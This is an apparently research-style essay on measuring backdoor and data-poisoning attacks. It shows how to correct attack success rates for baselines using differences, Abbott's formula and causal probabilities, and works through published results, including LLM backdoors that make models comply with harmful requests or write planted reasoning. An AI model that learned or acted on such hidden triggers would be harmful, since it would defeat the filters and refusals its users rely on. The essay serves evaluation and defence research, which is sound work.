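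The trigger effect, or how much the trigger changes the poisoned model's answers, is 62 points. Judging by the clean model, about 15 of those points may come from an effect that the trigger would have on any model.

The difference of differences removes both:

$$(90 - 28) - (35 - 20) = 47$$

These 47 points estimate how much of the trigger's effect the model learned from the poisoned data, so 47 is the closer answer if "the effect of the trigger" means the effect of the backdoor. If the phrase means what happens when someone adds the trigger to an input, the right answer is 62.

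Saha and colleagues' results nearly fill such a table. They trained classifiers to distinguish between two classes of ImageNet photographs, so every mistake on the source class counted as a success for the attacker. With the patch, a clean model misclassified 1.3% of source images and a poisoned model 56.3%, giving a poisoning effect of 55 points. Without the patch, they report only accuracy over both classes, which implies error rates of 0.7% for the clean model and 1.8% for the poisoned one. With equal numbers of test images in each class, the source-class error can be at most twice the overall error. The trigger effect is then between 53 and 56 points, and the difference of differences between 51 and 56. The choice of control hardly matters here because every baseline is close to zero.

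For the truck experiment, Dahme doesn't report how often a clean model classifies *patched* trucks as cars. The published rates show that the trigger effect was zero for trucks, but they aren't enough to calculate the poisoning effect or the difference of differences.

### What does the difference of differences assume?

Economists use the same calculation to estimate the effect of a policy, comparing how an outcome changes in a group that the policy affects and in one that it doesn't. As Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) explain in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, the calculation needs parallel trends, the assumption that the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy.

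In the backdoor example, we assume that the trigger would have raised the poisoned model's rate by 15 points even if the model had not learned it. The rate would then have gone from 28% to 43%, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining 47 points. Nobody can observe the 43%, because the poisoned model did learn the trigger.

The effects may not be equal in percentage points. The trigger raised the clean model's rate from 20% to 35%, multiplying it by 1.75. If it also multiplied the poisoned model's rate by 1.75, the rate without a backdoor would be 49% and the estimate would fall from 47 to 41 points. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes the same problem, in which trends that are parallel in ordinary units are generally not parallel in logarithms.

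Roth and Sant'Anna show that when each outcome is yes or no, changing the numbers used to code the individual answers, such as replacing 0 and 1 with 5 and 10, makes no difference. An evaluator can't use this result to decide whether a trigger should add the same number of points to two rates or multiply them by the same factor.

The assumption can fail badly when the untriggered rate is high. If the patch had raised a clean model's truck-to-car rate by ten points, the assumption would predict a rate of 105% for Dahme's poisoned model. The difference of differences would then be negative because rates can't exceed 100%, so it wouldn't show that poisoning had weakened the trigger.

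The problem doesn't arise in two cases. If the clean and poisoned models have the same untriggered rate, the difference of differences equals the poisoning effect, whatever the scale. If the trigger doesn't change the clean model's rate, the difference of differences equals the trigger effect. An evaluator can check both conditions in the table before relying on the calculation.

### How many clean models are enough?

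Training clean models is the main work in producing the full table, but one clean model can serve as the control for many attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a clean baseline for each combination of dataset and model, then tested backdoors at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Each baseline can serve as the control for all three rates. A labels-only control would need a new model for each rate, because the relabelled examples change.

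Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments on backdoor defences using three datasets and four types of network. That is at most 12 combinations, so training ten clean models for each would have taken only 120 runs, although testing each defence on those models would have required more compute.

Training clean versions of large language models takes far more compute. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each setting. Training a clean version for every combination of model size, amount of data and seed would have required 24 more models. For an attack that made models produce gibberish, they instead compared the poisoned models' output with and without the trigger. They also found that 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, whereas 250 were enough. The models that saw only 100 are nearly a clean control,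 and their results suggest that the trigger alone didn't cause the gibberish.

A single clean model can be misleading because training involves chance, such as random starting weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* used one fixed seed throughout, which makes the experiments easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the results would vary across seeds.

The *Sleeper Agent* results suggest that ASR can vary widely between runs. The standard error of the average ASR over 24 runs was 5.8 points, so individual runs had a standard deviation of about 28 points. With three runs, the standard error would have been about 16 points. Much of this variation may come from the choice of classes and patches, which also changed from run to run. The clean models' accuracy on the class under attack varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. In experiments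 like this, extra runs of the attack would improve the estimate more than extra clean models. The opposite could be true for a class with few training examples.

### Does the cause matter to the victim?

For someone deciding whether a filter is safe to use, the raw attack success rate is the right measure of harm, provided that it counts only abusive messages and that the trigger leaves them abusive. If 90% of abusive messages with the trigger get through, users see those messages whether the cause is a backdoor, class imbalance or a confusing pattern.

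The raw rate doesn't measure how much harm the attack caused. In the example above, a clean filter would have let through 20% of the same messages without the trigger, so poisoning and the trigger together added 70 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues also accept the raw ASR for methods presented as adversarial attacks, which they argue should be compared with other adversarial attacks on that measure. For methods presented as backdoors, they argue that researchers should subtract the successes that a clean model would also have produced. A method that combines both kinds of attack can be very harmful even if its backdoor contributes little.

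The cause also affects whether the victim will notice. Dahme's poisoned model fails on almost every truck, with or without the patch, so it does more everyday damage than a backdoor that needs a trigger, but it is also easier to detect. Dahme lists per-class accuracy checks as a way to catch relabelling but not backdoors. In this experiment, such a check would have caught both, because the backdoored model also misclassified trucks without the patch.

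Finally, the victim needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. In the example, removing the trigger from incoming messages would lower the rate from 90% to 28%. Retraining on clean data would lower it to 35% if attackers kept using the trigger, and doing both would lower it to 20%. Lowering it further would require a filter that recognises abuse better.

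## How should the baseline be combined with the raw rate?

An evaluator who measures a raw ASR of 83% and a baseline rate of 40% could report a rise of 43 percentage points, a corrected ASR of 72% or 80%, or a doubling. Each figure is arithmetically correct, but they measure different things, and some become useless when the baseline is close to zero or to 100%.

### Five figures from one test

Suppose a poisoned message filter classifies the same 200 abusive messages twice, first without the trigger and then with it. The target label is "harmless", so all 200 are non-target inputs. The control is the poisoned model's output on the untriggered messages, but the arithmetic would be the same if the control were a clean model's output on the triggered ones.

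| | "Harmless" with trigger | "Abusive" with trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" without trigger | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| "Abusive" without trigger | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

Write $A_0$ for the baseline rate and $A_1$ for the raw ASR.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate $A_0$ | 80/200 | 40% |
| Raw ASR $A_1$ | 166/200 | 83% |
| Difference $A_1 - A_0$ | (96 − 10)/200 | 43 points |
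| Rescaled difference $(A_1 - A_0)/(1 - A_0)$ | (96 − 10)/120 | 72% |
| Conditional rate | 96/120 | 80% |

The rescaled difference is the rise above the baseline divided by the largest rise possible, which is 100% minus the baseline. The conditional rate leaves out the 80 messages that the filter already called harmless without the trigger. It is the share of the other 120 that the filter called harmless once the trigger was added.

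The rescaled difference and the conditional rate both have a denominator of 120. They differ because of the ten messages that passed without the trigger and failed with it. The rescaled difference subtracts those ten from the 96 successes, while the conditional rate ignores them, so the conditional rate is never lower. The two are equal when the trigger moves no input away from the target.

Ignoring the losses can be badly misleading. If a trigger makes the filter decide by coin toss and the baseline is 50%, half of the blocked messages get through and half of the passing ones get blocked. The conditional rate is then 50%, even though the difference is zero. But an attacker who adds the trigger only to messages the filter has already blocked doesn't suffer those losses, so 80% is the right estimate for that attacker in the earlier example.

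With two labels and this control, the conditional rate equals the correct-only rate. With more labels they can differ, because the correct-only rate also excludes inputs that the control gave a third, wrong label.

Under either rule, a trigger that does nothing should score about zero, and readers can use this to check published figures. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) define ASR by the correct-only rule. Their models take an image of a handwritten digit and a second number from 0 to 9, and output the sum or the product. They report that one attack, FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the frequencies of the image, failed on both tasks, but its scores on an ordinary neural network were not zero. The middle column below assumes all ten digits and all ten numbers are equally common.

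| Task and target | Inputs whose answer is already the target | Published ASR of the failed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Sum, 9 | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sum, 13 | 6% | 5.9% |
| Product, 0 | 19% | 19.0% |
| Product, 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Product, 13 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Product, 24 | 4% | 3.8% |
| Product, 81 | 1% | 1.0% |

All eight scores are within 0.2 points of the target class's share of the test set. The published rates were therefore probably computed over all inputs, regardless of the formula in the paper, and the 19% for a product of zero is entirely baseline.

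This affects how to read one of their main results. They also tested a model in which fixed arithmetic rules compute the answer from the network's digit prediction. With 9 as the target sum, all four attacks scored about 10% on it. The all-inputs rate would be 10% for both a complete failure and a perfect attack. A perfect attack would score only 10% because a trigger that always makes the network predict, say, a 4 produces a sum of 9 for only one of the ten supplied numbers. The correct-only rate would have separated the two cases, at about 0% for the failure and 10% for the perfect attack.

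### What does the absolute value hide?

The attack success rate difference (ASRD) of Shen and colleagues is the plain difference with a clean model as the control, except that they take its absolute value:

$$\text{ASRD} = |\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,|$$

Here $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean model and $T_p$ the set of triggered test inputs. A higher ASRD is taken to mean a stronger attack. But an attack that lowers the rate from 50% to 30% gets the same ASRD as one that raises it from 30% to 50%. An attack could plausibly lower the rate, since Tabdoor seems to have pushed TabNet's predictions away from the target.

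The problem is worse for defences, which Shen and colleagues rank by how low the ASRD is. Their own defence, Trigger Breaker, trains on shuffled sentences and on blends of two sentences. It reduced the ASRD of the grammatical attack on BERT and SST-2 to 17.66 points. If the clean model's rate was still 25.46%, the defended model's ASR was either 43.12% or 7.80%. In the first case much of the backdoor survived, and in the second the defended model gave the target label less often than the clean model did. Readers could have distinguished the two cases from a signed difference of +17.66 or −17.66.

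Under the grammatical attack, the ASRD listed for ONION, the word-deleting defence, matches the ASRD without any defence to two decimal places for all six combinations of dataset and model. On BERT and SST-2, for example, it is 72.72, which is 98.18 minus 25.46. Either ONION changed none of the six rates by even a hundredth of a point, or the column contains the undefended figures. The table that summarizes ASRD for the style attack isn't reliable either, because it repeats the same numbers for all four styles. Readers should calculate the differences from the separate clean and poisoned rates.

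### An old correction for insecticides

The rescaled difference is about a century old. Entomologists call it Abbott's formula, after Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*. When they test an insecticide, some insects would have died anyway. Let $A_0$ be the share that die without it, and suppose that the insecticide kills a share $s$ of the rest. Total mortality is then

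$$A_1 = A_0 + (1-A_0)\,s \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

The CDC, the US public health agency, still uses the formula in its manual for testing mosquitoes. Testers divide about 100 mosquitoes among four bottles coated with insecticide and put 10 to 25 in an uncoated control bottle. If 50% of the exposed mosquitoes and 10% of the control group die, the corrected mortality is 40/90, or 44.4%.

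The manual also limits when testers may use the correction. They can usually ignore control mortality of up to 3% and should correct for anything above that, up to 20%. Above 20%, they should discard the test and repeat it, unless the mosquitoes are irreplaceable. By that standard, most of Shen and colleagues' results for rewritten sentences on SST-2 would be discarded, since their baselines range from 25% to 85%. Repeating a mosquito test may help because the next batch may be healthier, but repeating a backdoor test with the same model, trigger and target will give much the same baseline. To get a different baseline, the evaluator would have to change one of the three, most easily the target label.

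Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how well two people agree when they label the same items, has the same form:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two moderators who each call 90% of messages harmless would agree on 82% of messages by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Researchers calculate $p_e$ from how often each person uses each label, but an evaluator has to measure a model's baseline because it depends on the trigger and on which inputs the model confuses.

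The formula also gives the same result when target-class inputs are included, as long as they keep their label with and without the trigger. Suppose 1,800 harmless messages are added to the 200 abusive ones, and the filter passes all of them in both conditions. The all-inputs baseline is 1,880/2,000, or 94%, and the all-inputs ASR is 1,966/2,000, or 98.3%. The difference shrinks from 43 points to 4.3, but the rescaled difference is still 4.3/6, or 72%, because the harmless messages add the same number to both pass counts and to the total, and so cancel out of the numerator and the denominator. If target-class inputs keep their label, a reader who has only all-inputs rates can therefore recover the rescaled difference for non-target inputs.

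Subtracting only the target class's share of the test set removes only part of the baseline. Setting $A_0 = \pi$ in the formula converts the all-inputs rate to the non-target rate, which still includes its own baseline. The earlier estimate that CatBack got about 19% of frauds approved was calculated this way.

### When is it the probability that the trigger works?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that a cause would have produced an event, among cases where neither occurred. For a backdoor with untriggered inputs as the control, this is the chance that adding the trigger would make the model assign the target label to an input that doesn't already receive it. Tian and Pearl show that the rescaled difference equals this probability under two assumptions.

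One condition is exogeneity, which means that nothing else differs between the cases with and without the cause. This holds automatically when an evaluator runs the same inputs through the same model with and without the trigger, but it may not hold when the raw ASR and the baseline come from different papers.

The other is monotonicity. The trigger must never turn a target answer into a different one. The ten messages in the table violate this. Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl prove only that the probability of sufficiency (PS) lies within a range:

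$$\frac{\max(0,\;A_1-A_0)}{1-A_0} \;\le\; \text{PS} \;\le\; \frac{\min(A_1,\;1-A_0)}{1-A_0}$$

For the 200 messages, the probability of sufficiency lies between 72% and 100%. A medical study could not narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. But a model can process the same message with and without the trigger, so the evaluator can count the outcomes directly. The probability of sufficiency among these messages is the conditional rate, 80%.

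Published results usually give only the two rates, so the range of possible conditional rates can be very wide. Suppose 1,770 of 2,000 inputs (88.5%) receive the target label in the control and 1,800 (90%) do under attack. If the trigger moved 30 inputs to the target label and none away from it, the conditional rate is 30/230, or 13%. If it moved 130 to the target label and 100 away, the conditional rate is 130/230, or 57%. The two raw rates, their difference and the rescaled difference are the same in both cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow such ranges, but an evaluator who kept the individual predictions can calculate the conditional rate directly.

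Readers may also want to know what share of the messages that got through with the trigger needed it. Here the share is 96 of 166, or 58%. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity. The two rates alone give a lower bound of $1 - A_0/A_1$, or 52%. Epidemiologists often call that expression the "attributable fraction", but Tian and Pearl object that it can't be read as attribution without causal assumptions, which authors rarely state. They also mention that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk, since more than half of the cases must then be due to it. The trigger narrowly meets that test, because 83% is 2.1 times 40%.

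If the control is a clean model on triggered inputs, all these statements describe the effect of poisoning. The conditional rate is then the share of inputs that poisoning switched to the target class, among those the clean model did not already assign to that class.

### The formulas on published results

The next table applies the formulas to pairs of rates from Shen and colleagues. The style results are doubtful for the reasons given earlier, but they show what the formulas do at a high baseline.

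| Trigger, dataset and model | Clean | Poisoned | Difference | Rescaled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, SST-2, BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 points | 100% | 11.2 |
| Grammar, OLID, BERT | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.4 points | 99.2% | 26.4 |
| Grammar, SST-2, BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 points | 97.6% | 3.9 |
| Grammar, SST-2, LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% | 45.5 points | 86.8% | 2.0 |
| Bible style, SST-2, ALBERT | 80.03% | 97.79% | 17.8 points | 88.9% | 1.2 |
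| Poetry style, hate speech, BERT | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.5 points | 13.0% | 1.02 |

For the grammatical trigger on BERT and SST-2, subtracting the baseline lowers the raw ASR by a quarter, while rescaling lowers it by less than one point. Both results are reasonable. Subtraction gives the net share of sentences whose answer poisoning changed, about 73%. Rescaling divides that share by the 75% that could have changed, since the clean model already gave the target label to the other 25%.

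The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. The grammatical attack on the LSTM is more than twice as strong as the Bible-style attack on ALBERT when measured by the difference, but the Bible-style attack is slightly ahead when measured by the rescaled difference. The difference is better for measuring how much damage poisoning added, and the rescaled difference is better for measuring how reliably the backdoor works on inputs that would not receive the target label without it.

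Neither the difference nor the rescaled difference measures only the backdoor. In the earlier example of one backdoor at three class ratios, the trigger always lowered a message's hostility score by 1. Yet as the ratio went from 1:1 to 99:1, the difference fell from 34 to 32 to 9 points, and the rescaled difference rose from 41% to 70% to 89%. The rescaled difference uses Abbott's formula, which assumes that an insecticide is equally deadly to every insect that would otherwise have survived, but a trigger doesn't affect all blocked messages equally. At 99:1, most of the messages that the clean filter still blocks score just above its threshold, so a small drop lets them through. Converting both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracting, $\Phi^{-1}(A_1) - \Phi^{-1}(A_0)$, would give exactly 1 at every ratio, but only because the example's scores were normally distributed.

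A correction can't make two rates comparable if they count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, rest on comparisons of success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. For example, the 43 points from the filter and the 4.3 points for the same filter with harmless messages included are both "the difference", but they measure different things.

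#### Baselines near 100%

The rescaled difference becomes unstable at high baselines because it divides by the little room that is left. It can be rewritten as one minus a ratio of failure rates:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1-A_1}{1-A_0}$$

A one-point error in the raw ASR changes the rescaled difference $s$ by $1/(1-A_0)$ points, which is 1.3 points at a baseline of 25.46% and 8.7 points at 88.55%. If the baseline for the poetry attack on hate speech had been one point higher, $s$ would have fallen from 13% to 5%. For the same attack, $s$ is 25% on ALBERT and 6% on DistilBERT, although the plain differences for the three models are all between 0.7 and 2.7 points.

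When the raw ASR is below the baseline, the rescaled difference is negative and has no lower limit. For example, a baseline of 95% and a raw ASR of 80% give −300%. The formula also overrates attacks with a raw ASR of 100%, because their rescaled difference is 100% whether the baseline was 9% or 99%. When the baseline is 100%, as for the constant classifier, the formula is zero divided by zero and there is nothing to correct.

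#### Baselines near zero

Dividing the raw ASR by the baseline can mislead when the baseline is low. In the table, the grammatical attack on OLID has a ratio of 26 and the inserted words on SST-2 have a ratio of 11, yet both work on practically every sentence. The ratios differ mostly because the clean model errs on 4% of inputs in the first case and 9% in the second. A trigger that raised the rate from 0.1% to 2% would have a ratio of 20, even though it would fail 98% of the time. With 10,000 test inputs, a 0.1% baseline is ten mistakes by the clean model, and five more would cut the ratio by a third.

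Shen and colleagues divide the baseline by the raw ASR and call an attack significantly overestimated when the result is more than 0.25. Since the raw ASR can't exceed 100%, this flags every attack with a baseline above 25%, even if its raw ASR is 100%. The grammatical attack on BERT and SST-2 is flagged with a ratio of 0.26, although its rescaled difference is 97.6%.

Small baselines matter for attacks that rarely succeed. *Low-ASR Backdoors* notes that researchers usually design attacks to maximize ASR and that this has shaped how they evaluate defences. A baseline of 8.92% matters little when the raw ASR is 100%. If an attacker deliberately kept the raw ASR at 15%, the same baseline would account for more than half of it.

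### Averaging over classes and resampling

Some evaluators deal with imbalance by giving each class equal weight. For a target $t$ among $K$ classes, the class-averaged ASR is

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq t} A_k$$

where $A_k$ is the share of triggered inputs of class $k$ that receive the target label. This stops one large source class from dominating. In the Melbourne vehicle data of *Poisoned Acoustics*, there are about 8,100 cars, 600 trams and between 220 and 260 recordings of each of the other four classes. Suppose a trigger made a model label 95% of cars as trucks, but only 20% of trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. The pooled non-target rate would be 84% and the class average 35%. The attack works on cars and not much else, which the pooled rate conceals.

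Averaging the ASR over classes doesn't remove the baseline and can increase it. Suppose the target is "car" and a clean model mistakes 10% of trams and 60% of each rarer class for cars. The pooled baseline is 41%, but the class average is 50% because averaging gives more weight to the rare classes, which the model handles worst. The constant classifier scores 100% either way. An evaluator who averages the raw ASR over classes therefore has to average the baseline the same way before combining the two.

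An average also hides differences between classes. Pang and colleagues split the classes into frequent, medium and rare groups, which showed that logit adjustment mainly affected triggered images from rare classes. Averages over several *target* labels need the same care. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) reports the minimum and maximum ASR as well as the mean, in tests where different triggers made a model mistake a voice for different speakers. With 50 targets, the mean ASR was 65.98%, but targets ranged from 50.33% to 93.20%. Going from 10 targets to 20 raised the mean from 72.29% to 75.40%, while the lowest rate fell slightly, from 53.75% to 53.16%.

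Weighting source classes equally also makes the result noisier. If one class has 1,000 test inputs and another has 10, and the trigger works on half of each, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the pooled rate and 7.9 for the class average.

Resampling the test set to equal class sizes has much the same effect as averaging and, as the message filter showed, doesn't remove the non-target baseline. Copying rare inputs until the classes match adds no information, because a test set with ten frauds copied a hundred times still contains only ten distinct frauds.

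Resampling the *training* set is a bigger intervention because it produces a different model and may change the attack. In the imbalanced MNIST experiment from *RPP*, about 6,000 images were labelled as zeros, and 18 of them were poisoned. A developer who randomly kept only 30 of these images, to match the other digits, would have about a 91% chance of removing every poisoned one. The ASR would then collapse for a reason unrelated to the baseline. Copying images can instead increase the number of poisoned ones. If a clean-label attacker poisons 15 images in a class of 150 and the developer includes each image in that class ten times, the model trains on 150 poisoned images.

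Balanced training data doesn't remove the need for a control. BERT had a baseline of 25% with the grammatical trigger on SST-2, which is balanced.

### How many inputs are enough?

Excluding inputs that already belong to the target class makes the rate more meaningful, but it leaves few inputs to calculate the rate from when that class is the majority. A fifth of the credit card data is 56,962 transactions, of which about 98 are frauds. If half of the triggered inputs received the target label, the 95% margin of error would be 0.4 percentage points on all 56,962 transactions and 10 points on the frauds alone.

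The margin for a difference depends on how many answers changed. In the table of 200 messages, give each message +1 if the trigger moved it to the target, −1 if the trigger moved it away, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the difference, 0.43. The mean of their squares is $(96+10)/200 = 0.53$. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.53 - 0.43^2}{200}} = 0.0415$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 43 ± 8 points. The usual approximation for a ratio of paired rates gives an interval of 61% to 79% for the rescaled difference of 72%. The conditional rate of 80% has an interval of 72% to 86%.

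Treating the two rates as coming from separate groups would give ± 9 points, nearly the same as with pairing. Pairing helps much more when the rates are close and few answers change. In the example with rates of 88.5% and 90%, treating the groups as separate gives a difference of 1.5 ± 1.9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The paired interval is 1.5 ± 0.5 if only 30 answers changed, all towards the target, but 1.5 ± 1.5 if 130 changed one way and 100 the other. Whether such a small difference is convincing therefore depends on how many answers changed in each direction.

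Narrowing the interval for the filter from 8 points to 5 would take about 530 abusive messages. The same precision for an attack with similar effects on fraud detection would take about 530 frauds, but the public dataset contains only 492.

#### Rates close to 0% or 100%

With few inputs and an extreme rate, the textbook interval fails. The backdoored model in *Poisoned Acoustics* classified 37 of 39 trucks as cars. The usual formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 88% to 102%. Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate and not from the observed one. It contains every $p$ for which

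$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 37 of 39, the centre is 90.8% and the margin is 7.7 points, so the interval runs from 83% to 99%. The same formula is also useful when the measured baseline is zero. If a clean model mistook none of 39 trucks for cars, its true rate could still be as high as 9%.

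#### Training the model again

All these intervals describe a single trained model and leave out the variation between training runs.

*Poisoned Acoustics* reports intervals for its label-flipping attack based on the variation across three training runs at each poisoning rate. At the highest rate, the ASR was 95.7% with an interval of 92.0% to 99.4%, which matches three runs with 37, 37 and 38 successes out of 39. This interval is narrower than the Wilson interval for a single run, but if all three runs used the same 39 trucks, repeating the training revealed little about how the model would treat other trucks. Pooling the runs as 112 successes out of 117 would be wrong for the same reason. At the middle rate, where the published figures fit 35, 38 and 38 successes, the interval runs from 83.8% to 100%. With only three runs, a single run with three fewer successes is enough to make the interval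 that wide.

Corallo and colleagues' results vary widely between runs, although the standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images, enough to measure any one model's rate to within about a percentage point. For BadNets on the product task, with 13 as the target, they report a mean ASR of 0.599 and a standard deviation of 0.489 over five runs. Those numbers fit three runs in which the attack worked almost every time and two in which it never worked. With 1 as the target, the mean of 0.801 and standard deviation of 0.395 fit four successes and one failure. No run had an ASR near either mean. Listing the five results, or saying that the backdoor worked in three of the five runs, would be more informative. The Wilson interval for that share is 23% to 88%.

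When the control is a clean model, its training varies too. With $m_1$ poisoned and $m_0$ clean models, whose rates have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_0$ across runs, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{m_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{m_0}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points across poisoned models and 15 across clean ones, which is plausible if the baseline comes from a rare class that the model barely learns. With ten poisoned models and one clean model, the difference between their mean rates has a standard error of about 15 points. Training nine more clean models reduces it to 5. With the untriggered-input control, each poisoned model is its own control, so the evaluator can calculate the difference within each run and measure how much it varies between runs.

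## Does the correction apply to language models that generate text?

A chatbot's answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so it has no majority class. The attacker instead chooses a behaviour, such as insulting the user or complying with a harmful request, and the raw ASR is the share of triggered prompts whose responses show it. The baseline depends on what the model already tends to do. If the model already complies with most harmful requests, usually answers "yes", or favours option A in multiple-choice questions, an attack that targets that behaviour will have a high baseline. The correction therefore still applies, but the share of the ASR it removes can range from almost none to almost all.

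### Rates with and without the trigger

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, reports the ASR with and without the trigger for models before and after the attack. The table shows four of its results for BadNets, which uses a rare word as the trigger in this benchmark.

| Target behaviour | Model | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
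|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed refusal | Llama-2-7B | 0.30% | 0.21% | 2.50% | 94.50% |
| A chosen sentiment label | Llama-2-7B | 52.15% | 53.66% | 56.18% | 100% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama-2-13B | 10.53% | 15.79% | 9.09% | 90.91% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Mistral-7B | 84.47% | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% |

The original model almost never gives the fixed refusal, so the refusal baseline hardly matters. The sentiment task is ordinary classification with two labels. If the labels were equally common, a perfect classifier would output the target label on about 50% of all inputs, so most of the sentiment baseline may be correct answers.

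The last two rows have nearly the same raw ASR, but the attack added 75 percentage points over the original model on triggered requests for Llama-2-13B and only 7 for Mistral-7B. Even those 7 points could be chance, since 89.80% matches 44 successes out of 49, which has a Wilson interval of 78% to 96%. The baseline compliance rates of the original Llama-2-13B are also imprecise. Both are multiples of 1/19, so they may come from as few as 19 prompts, and 3 out of 19 has an interval of 6% to 38%.

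*BackdoorLLM* includes a yes-or-no task in which the attacker wants the opposite of the correct answer, so every wrong answer counts as a success. The clean Llama-2-7B had an error rate of up to 35.5%, which rose to 49.2% under attack, about the same as random guessing. On Llama-3-70B, the same attack raised the error rate from 19.3% to 74.6%. A second measure counts responses that contain the attacker's planted reasoning step, which a clean model would hardly ever write. By that measure, the attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 95.0% of the time, so it changed the model's reasoning far more often than its answers.

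Other tests ask the model to choose between two given responses, one of them toxic or biased. In the toxicity test, Llama-3-8B chose the unwanted response 95.57% of the time before the attack and 80.71% during it. The baseline could be this high because the model tends to choose the first option and the unwanted response usually came first. Swapping the order of the responses would show whether this is the cause.

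### When success means "did not refuse"

In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues define a separate rate for clean inputs, the share of untriggered prompts on which a model shows the target behaviour. For harmful requests, they define ASR as one minus the refusal rate and detect refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". A model that never refuses therefore scores 100% even without a backdoor, as the constant classifier does when the target is the majority class.

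They tested one backdoor attack on several small models, using 50 harmful requests.

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Llama-3B | 96% | 10% | 86 points |
| Llama-3B after extra safety training | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 82% | 0% | 82 points |

The trigger has no measurable effect on the model with the highest raw ASR. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra training, which was meant to teach refusal, destroyed this model's ability to refuse. Garbled responses would also score 100%, because they contain no refusal phrases. Llama-1B had no safety training before the attack, so it probably complied with most requests from the start.

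Ignoring the untriggered rate can also change which model looks most vulnerable. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse a triggered harmful request. They found the highest ASR on GPT-2 (95.2%) and the lowest on TinyLlama (85.7%), and concluded that the attack was more effective on models outside the Llama family. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses, which was 78.9% for GPT-2 and 98.7% for TinyLlama. The untriggered ASRs are therefore 21.1% and 1.3%, so the trigger added 74 percentage points on GPT-2 and 84 on TinyLlama. The test may have been too small to establish either ranking. GPT-2's clean accuracy is consistent with 15 refusals out of 19 requests, and in a sample that small one response would change the rate by about five points.

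### Why the original model can be the wrong control

On Mistral-7B, the attack lowered the untriggered rate from 84.47% to 57.92%. The attack's training data included refusals of untriggered harmful requests, which probably made the model safer when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, the backdoored model was therefore 32 points more compliant than without it, but only 7 points more compliant than the original model. A true clean model would have learned from the same refusals without the poisoned examples, and its rate could be far below the original model's 83.21%.

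*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* gives a clearer example. Its experiments train a small model to refuse harmful requests, using a larger model with a hidden backdoor as the teacher. Another model, Llama Guard 3, then classifies the responses as safe or harmful. The next table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's rates on one set of harmful requests.

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger |
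|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| After training with 1% poisoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After training with 10% poisoning | 53.5% | 0.0% |

The model was trained to refuse all of these requests unless they carried the trigger. The model trained with 1% poisoning is nearly a clean control, and measured against it, the backdoor's effect is 53.5 points. Subtracting the original model's triggered rate from 53.5% instead leaves about one point, as if the backdoor had failed.

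### How does repeated sampling raise the baseline?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different responses. Some evaluators sample several and count the prompt as a success if any response shows the target behaviour. If each independent sample shows it with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

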